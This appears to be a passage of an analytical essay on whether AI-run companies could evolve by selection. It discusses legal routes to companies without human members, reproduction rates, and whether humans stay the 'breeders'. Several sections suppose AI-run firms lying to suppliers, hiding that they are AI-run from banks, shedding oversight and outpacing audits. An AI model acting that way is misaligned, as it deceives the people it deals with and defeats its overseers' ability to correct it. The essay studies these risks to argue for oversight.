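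Bayern replies that a definition can't override a statute's operative rules, and that New York's rules let an LLC exist for a time without members. He adds that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, whatever pronouns the statute uses. He seems right about the pronouns, but a rule that lets an LLC go without members temporarily is weak support for letting it do so permanently. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, also finds Bayern's reading of the statutes questionable, but he takes the idea seriously and fears it.

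Bayern describes alternatives that avoid this problem. A founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. LoPucki accepts that this could work. A founder could also recruit human members who will never act together. Bayern imagines 1,000 scattered strangers, 990 of whom must agree before anything can change. If 20 of them have accepted a small payment to always vote no, at most 980 can agree, so the software stays in control. Only one state would need to allow such arrangements, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

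In a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern points out that a single cooperating human would be enough anyway, since nobody disputes that an LLC can have one member. But he considers this arrangement fragile because that person could rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the profits.

An owner who can take a firm's profits can also decide not to found more firms. Without such an owner, a firm's number of offspring would depend more on its own earnings and configuration, so Godfrey-Smith's S would be higher. The software running the firm could also register more companies and put other software in charge of them. LoPucki reports that Bayern compares legal personhood to fire, because anyone who has it can pass it on. But even if Bayern's method removed a firm's owner, each new company would still need a human's name for its US tax number and bank account.

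### LoPucki's warning and what has happened since

LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because the software running them can't be imprisoned and can copy or sacrifice itself without hesitation. The software could also conceal its identity by doing business in the company's name.

He doubts that governments could prevent this, because they compete to sell company registrations. A company can do business almost anywhere, and the law of the place where it registered still governs it. In 2005, more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from selling registrations. If one state banned companies run by software, another could profit by accepting them. Most AI-run firms might then descend from firms registered in the most permissive state, however strict the others were.

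When LoPucki wrote, a bill to make American companies identify the people who controlled them had been before Congress for nine years, and he thought it was unlikely to pass. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, and Arbel and colleagues note that only certain foreign companies still have to report. The UK, by contrast, has tightened its rules. Companies House publishes the names of people with significant control of a company, and those people must now verify their identities.

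No court appears to have ruled on a company set up by Bayern's method, but American courts have considered decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). Members of a DAO typically vote with digital tokens, and its rules run partly as programs on a blockchain. In 2023 a federal court in California ruled that a regulator could sue Ooki DAO, even though nobody had registered it as a company. In 2024 another judge in California allowed a case to proceed on the theory that some large investors in Lido DAO were its partners, which could make them liable for its debts. Both cases give people who run such organizations a reason to register them.

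Carla Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several US states changed their business law to accommodate businesses that run entirely on code. Wyoming, for instance, has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021. Idaho and Utah, however, have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. These laws may not stop Bayern's method, since the legal person would be an ordinary company and the AI would only make its decisions.

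### Making each new company cheaper

Delaware also allows one LLC to contain many "series", each with its own assets, debts and contracts. The LLC's owners can create some kinds of series through the operating agreement, without filing anything new. Our stationery shop could therefore make its hundredth outlet legally separate at almost no cost.

The savings apply only to registration. Each series would still need accounts with banks and suppliers, which may be reluctant to deal with an unfamiliar kind of customer. If the LLC kept poor records, creditors of one series might claim the assets of another. A parent that wanted its subsidiaries to fail independently might decide that ordinary companies were worth the extra cost.

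Laws for DAOs could also save money by giving legal effect to decisions that members and programs make on a blockchain, so that a new organization needs fewer meetings and signatures. But these laws are still written for organizations that involve people. Wyoming's 2024 law for non-profit DAOs requires at least 100 members, which would be expensive to arrange for every copy unless the same people joined all of them.

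### Whether firms could take over the machinery

Sometimes things form a Darwinian population only because of their surroundings. Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, calls groups "Darwinian-like" if outside conditions make them vary, reproduce and inherit traits. He calls them "Darwinian" if internal mechanisms do this, which helps them withstand a change in their surroundings.

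Bourrat used a simulation to test whether groups could move from the first condition to the second. Cells lived on 200 patches of food. Fast-dividing cells tended to leave their patch, while slow-dividing ones were sticky and tended to stay. When cells could move at any time, the fast-dividing ones took over.

In another version, cells could leave only at fixed intervals, when one slow-dividing cell from each patch had a chance to found a new group. Slow-dividing cells then took over, because fast-dividing ones often used up their food before they could spread.

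Bourrat then lifted the restriction after 1,500 cell generations. Cells kept dividing slowly for the rest of the 30,000 generations if the intervals were short and the patches could feed only small groups, but returned to dividing quickly if the intervals were long and the groups large. Where slow division lasted, a slight increase in speed used up the food too soon, so small mutations couldn't lead back to fast division. Bourrat describes the results as preliminary, and they depend on the link he assumed between division speed and stickiness.

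Company law and banks impose boundaries on AI-run firms, much as Bourrat's restriction did on his cells. Separate registrations, accounts and debts limit how freely money and losses can move between a parent and its subsidiaries. If a subsidiary kept its own budget only because the law required it, the group would be Darwinian-like, and its members might merge into one firm as soon as the rules changed. A subsidiary whose agents worked better with a separate budget and memory might stay separate anyway. Researchers could look for this difference by checking whether groups of AI-run firms merge after moving to places with looser rules.

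Firms might also build some of the scaffold themselves. Bourrat suggests a version of his model in which dead cells or waste form a barrier around each patch, so the cells confine themselves. Similarly, an AI-run firm could become a registered agent or a cloud provider and help set up companies for others. In the UK, Companies House already authorizes some private firms to verify directors' identities.

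But a firm that founded companies for any paying client would help its competitors multiply along with its own offspring. It would also still depend on governments, because only they can create legal persons and license banks. AI-run firms could take over much of the paperwork, but governments would still have to approve it.

### Firms that are easy to approve

Suppose every new firm has to pass six independent checks. If its chance of passing each one is 99%, it will open 94% of the time. If the chance is 90%, it will open only 53% of the time, since

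0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

With the same number of attempts, a configuration that is slightly easier to approve would leave almost 1.8 times as many offspring. A more profitable configuration could leave fewer offspring than the easier one unless its extra profit paid for many more attempts.

These checks would select among configurations only if new firms inherited whatever made their parents easy to approve. A firm could pass on an ordinary line of business and a habit of keeping clear records through its files, but not its owner's good credit history. Subsidiaries with the same owner would still benefit from that history, much as Detroit's spinoffs shared their parents' location, but an outside licensee would not.

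Gatekeepers may also favour dishonest firms. If banks rejected applicants that admitted to being AI-run, firms whose agents concealed it would open more accounts and found more subsidiaries. New firms that copied the agents' instructions would inherit this behaviour.

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form, the "A-corp", that would make concealment harder. AI agents would run the company, publicly identified humans would own it, and every action would carry a digital signature identifying the company. An AI manager with the main key could give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100.

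They expect selection to improve these companies because an A-corp that gave too much control to agents with conflicting goals would waste its money, run out of computing power and close. This argument requires only subset selection, which could explain why the remaining A-corps are well organized, but not how they would keep getting better.

Arbel and colleagues also doubt that agents would create a new A-corp for every task, because each would need registration and capital, and too many companies would get in the way of the business. They point out that AT&T hasn't founded millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. The strength of this limit depends partly on policy. A government could slow the reproduction of all AI-run firms by raising registration fees or minimum capital. If its register recorded which company had founded which, it could instead bar firms that had committed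 fraud from founding new subsidiaries, so that their configurations spread less.

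## How many rounds of selection could happen and who does the selecting

In one round of selection, AI-run firms trade, some close, and others found new firms. A round lasts about one generation, the average time from a firm's founding to the founding of its offspring. If higher fees made firms wait longer before founding others, fewer rounds would fit into a year.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection depends on the number of generations, not the number of years. He expects that several generations of AIs will eventually fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. Copying an agent's files may take only minutes, but a firm also has to trade before its results can affect how many new firms it founds.

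### How long a better configuration takes to spread

Suppose firms with a better configuration leave 10% more firms to the next round than other firms do, and new firms copy their parents faithfully. If p is the share of firms with the better configuration, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by 10% each round. Going from 1% to 99% of firms means going from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 99 to 1, a factor of 9,801. The number of rounds this takes is

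ln(9,801) / ln(1.1) ≈ 96

With an advantage of only 1%, it takes about 924 rounds.

| Length of a round | With a 10% advantage | With a 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 960 years | 9,200 years |
| One month | 8 years | 77 years |
| One day | 3 months | 2.5 years |

These times are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the advantages or the generation times of AI-run firms. Ten years is a short generation time for human-run firms, because American carmakers and chipmakers were most likely to have spinoffs at 15 to 18 years old.

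The table also starts after the riskiest stage, when only one firm has the new configuration and its line may end by chance. If each firm produces a random number of successor firms, Poisson-distributed with an average of 1.1, the line has only about an 18% chance of lasting. Once the better configuration has spread, further rounds of selection have no effect unless new variation appears.

### Judging firms too soon

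Short rounds give firms little time to show how good they are. Suppose true profitability varies among firms with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, while luck makes each firm's daily profit vary by 100% of the mean. Averaging over n days divides the variance due to luck by n. If offspring inherit their parents' true profitability, the share of the variation in results that is heritable is

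0.1² / (0.1² + 1/n) = n / (n + 100)

This is about 1% after one trading day and 50% after 100 days. An owner who copies the firms with the best results after a single day is mostly copying lucky ones.

The gain in average profit from one round, as a percentage of the mean, is

i × 10% × √(n / (n + 100))

where i is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen firms' results exceed the average. If owners copy the best half of the firms and close the rest, i is about 0.8. The formula contains a square root because luck also spreads the results further apart, so the chosen firms stand further above the average, although mostly by luck.

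The last two columns of the table show the total gains over 100 calendar days, assuming new variation keeps replacing what selection uses up.

| Trading days per round | Heritable share | Gain per round | Gain per 100 days, instant founding | Gain per 100 days, founding takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.8% | 79% | 2.6% |
| 21 | 17% | 3.3% | 16% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 4.3% |

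A daily round of selection gains only about a seventh as much as a 100-day round. But if founding a firm is instant and free, 100 daily rounds fit into the same period and together gain 14 times as much. If founding takes 30 days, daily rounds do worst, and it is best to let firms trade for about 21 days before choosing which to copy.

Founding firms also costs money. If each new firm cost ten days of an average firm's profit, an owner who replaced half of the firms every day would spend five times as much on founding as all the firms earned. Replacing half every 100 days would cost 5% of profits.

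In small populations, chance can also rival selection, especially when rounds are short. A firm that is truly 10% more profitable than average has a 54% chance of finishing in the more profitable half after one day, and an 84% chance after 100 days. If owners replace the less profitable half with one copy of each firm in the more profitable half, that firm leaves an average of 1.08 firms, counting itself, after a daily round and 1.68 after a 100-day round. In a population of 12, the 8% advantage from a daily round is barely enough to outweigh chance. Chance also removes roughly a tenth of the heritable variation each round, so almost none would be left after 100 daily rounds unless new changes replaced it.

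The calculation also makes short rounds look more reliable than they are, because it treats each day's luck as independent. A stationery shop that does well every day in September may be selling to parents before the school term. Its owner would learn little from ninety more days like that about how the shop will do in spring.

### Why a generation would rarely last a day

To pay for a copy every day from its own profits, a firm would have to earn its entire starting capital daily. At the profits firms made in the AutoVend simulation, a firm running on GPT-6.1 Sol could have paid for a copy every 27 days on average, and one running on Kimi K3 about every 138 days. Investors could shorten the wait by supplying the money, but they would then help decide which firms multiplied.

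Customers take time to show whether a business is any good. An owner who judged Andon Labs' Stockholm café by its first two weeks might have opened several more before sales fell.

Contracts further delay evidence of how well a firm is doing. Suppliers often allow a month for payment, and customers can return goods or dispute card payments weeks after a sale. A firm can look profitable after its first week because its bills haven't arrived. If owners copied firms that quickly, selection would favour firms that postpone their costs. A lease of several years also makes closing a weak shop expensive, so weak firms may stay open for many rounds of selection.

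Registration is easier to speed up because a founder can register companies in advance, though banks may still take weeks to open accounts. A purely digital business that sells small services for immediate payment could have generations of perhaps a few weeks, much shorter than a shop's. But its owner would learn little from each round unless the business made many sales a day.

Selection would tend to shorten generations. Suppose each firm of one type becomes an average of 1.1 firms every month, and each firm of another type becomes two firms every year. In a year, the monthly type multiplies by 3.1 and the yearly type by two, even though the yearly type produces far more firms per round. Types that reproduce quickly could therefore take over a market even if their firms were somewhat worse, as long as capital and customers didn't run out.

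### Hendrycks's case for selfish AIs

Hendrycks is more concerned with what AIs would become than with how fast they evolve. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He thinks competition will favour such AIs because they have more options. In his example, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, and less responsible ones tell them not to get caught. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when this is profitable and safe. Competitors then have to adopt similar agents or fall behind.

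In this account, competition also weakens oversight. If an agent goes months without needing correction, its owner saves money by no longer checking it. Later the owner gives it vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire.

Extra options, such as lying, help a firm only if others don't react to them. A supplier that catches an AI-run shop lying can demand payment in advance, and the shop's bank can close its account. Hendrycks's argument is therefore more convincing for misconduct that people rarely discover.

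Hendrycks also considers the objection that people choose which AIs to copy. He replies that competition leaves humans little choice. If a company selects the most competitive agent because it would otherwise lose business, he thinks we may as well call this natural selection. He cites Godfrey-Smith's view that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology.

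### Dogs, aircraft and chess programs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) think this distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that Hendrycks's conclusion depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents. Selfishness helps wild animals survive and breed, but breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding.

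Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. A domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AIs. An owner who copied whichever AI-run firms evaded the most tax would also be breeding them.

Competition has made some technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But plane crashes are hard to hide, and an aircraft design usually stays in service for decades, so regulators have time to learn from accidents before its successor appears. An AI-run firm's lies to its suppliers would be easier to hide, and the firm could have several generations of descendants before anybody complained.

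Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent direction makes evolution less typically Darwinian. This seems right when designers start again from scratch or combine ideas from many sources, because the new version then owes less to any one parent. It is less convincing when people only choose the parents. Farmers turned a wild grass into maize over thousands of years by saving seed from the plants they preferred, which is a clear case of cumulative selection. People could likewise build up improvements in AI-run firms by choosing which ones to breed from, although these would be the improvements those people wanted.

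*Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes a similar distinction. It separates "breeder" scenarios, where humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Müller and colleagues are less confident than Boudry and Friederich that breeders will stay in control. In passages Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue that farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect how easily they can manage the animal, whereas people who breed AIs select for cognitive ability, and human control depends on humans having more of it than the AIs. Müller and colleagues also note that anyone can copy and modify open-weight models, so no single breeder is in charge.

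Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different aims produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and he thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. He also points out that chess programs far surpass the best human players but are no harder to control than they used to be. But chess programs are a poor guide to AI-run firms, because they don't hold money or write the reports their owners use to judge them.

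Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) raise a different problem in *Reply to Boudry*, published in July. They argue that breeders can assess complex AIs only by their behaviour, so their tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Short rounds of selection would make this worse. Suppose a habit raises a firm's daily profit but has a one in 1,000 chance each day of ruining it. Only 0.1% of firms with this habit would fail during a one-day trial, compared with about 10% during a 100-day trial. Owners who selected firms daily would spread the habit widely before they saw much of the damage.

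### When people stop acting as breeders

Owners clearly act as breeders if they inspect each firm and decide whether to copy it. They do less of the selecting if they only set a rule, such as letting any firm found a subsidiary once it has saved $100,000, and don't judge the firms that meet it. Spore.fun's developers set such a threshold, and traders' enthusiasm largely determined which agents reached it.

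Even an owner who approves each subsidiary may know too little to choose well. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that AI managers will know everything about a company while its outside shareholders know "roughly nothing". If the shareholders rely on reports written by the firm's agents, they are selecting for good reports, which may not reflect how well the subsidiaries perform.

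Customers select without meaning to. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for people keeping their favourite animals with no plan to change the breed. Suzuki mentions a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pays for copies of itself by selling digital images, so buyers determine which versions multiply. Shoppers could influence AI-run firms in the same way, but only through what they notice, such as prices and service. Shoppers who never hear that a firm lies to its suppliers can't select against the lying.

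Regulators can ban a practice, prevent a firm from founding others, and look at records that customers never see. But most regulators act only after a complaint or an inspection, so their influence depends on how many generations pass before they do.

Agents may also do some of the selecting. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates selection among existing AI variants from the inheritance of learned improvements and from agents' own decisions about where to search for better versions. If a firm's agents choose which configurations to test and copy, humans no longer direct selection, but it still isn't blind. Boudry and Friederich think highly intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution this way. Whether this would be good for people would depend on the agents' goals.

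We need a test of whether humans still control reproduction that is easier to check than their intentions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose asking whether a system can start new copies by itself, whether its prompts and memory persist in the copies, and what can change or select them. They would require developers to keep records of descent and to make every variant revocable. An owner of AI-run firms who couldn't tell which firm had founded which, or couldn't stop a configuration from spreading, would not meet these requirements.

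### How often breeders would have to review firms

Suppose lying to suppliers lets a firm leave 10% more firms to the next round than honest firms do, and the liars' offspring also lie. Every k rounds, reviewers inspect all the firms and close a fraction d of the liars. Lying becomes less common only if

1.1ᵏ × (1 − d) < 1

The table gives the longest interval between reviews that keeps lying from spreading.

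| Share of liars each review closes | Rounds between reviews | If a round lasts a month | If a round lasts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | About a month | About a day |
| 50% | 7.3 | About 7 months | About a week |
| 90% | 24 | 2 years | About 3½ weeks |

If each round of selection took ten years, a review that caught half of the liars would need to happen only once in 70 years to keep lying from spreading. Courts and journalists are slow, but they can easily keep up with human-run firms that reproduce at this rate. If AI-run firms went through a round every month, lying would spread even with an annual audit that caught half of the liars.

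Reviews can also favour liars that are harder to detect. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control of AI to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria unless they kill all the bacteria. Suppose one liar in 100 hides its lies well, and each review closes half of the ordinary liars but only 10% of the well-hidden ones. After eight reviews, the well-hidden liars outnumber the others. With daily rounds and weekly reviews, this takes two months, and the number of well-hidden liars per honest firm grows by about 75% between reviews.

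Boudry agrees that attempts to eradicate freely reproducing AIs would favour those that are harder to destroy. He expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Reviewers of AI-run firms could do as well as antivirus companies if they improved their methods every few weeks, but not if they had to wait years for a change in the law.

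Humans can more reliably remain the breeders by reviewing each firm before it founds another. Reviewers then can't fall behind, because each firm has to wait for their review. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues go further and want centralized human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

Reviews take time, so owners have a reason to skip them. If a round lasts 30 days without a review and 37 days with one, and the number of firms grows by 10% a round, unreviewed firms will multiply by about 3.2 in a year and reviewed firms by about 2.6. Owners who skipped the review would gain about 25% a year on those who didn't, which is the kind of pressure Hendrycks describes. A company register or a bank could remove this advantage by requiring the same review of every firm.
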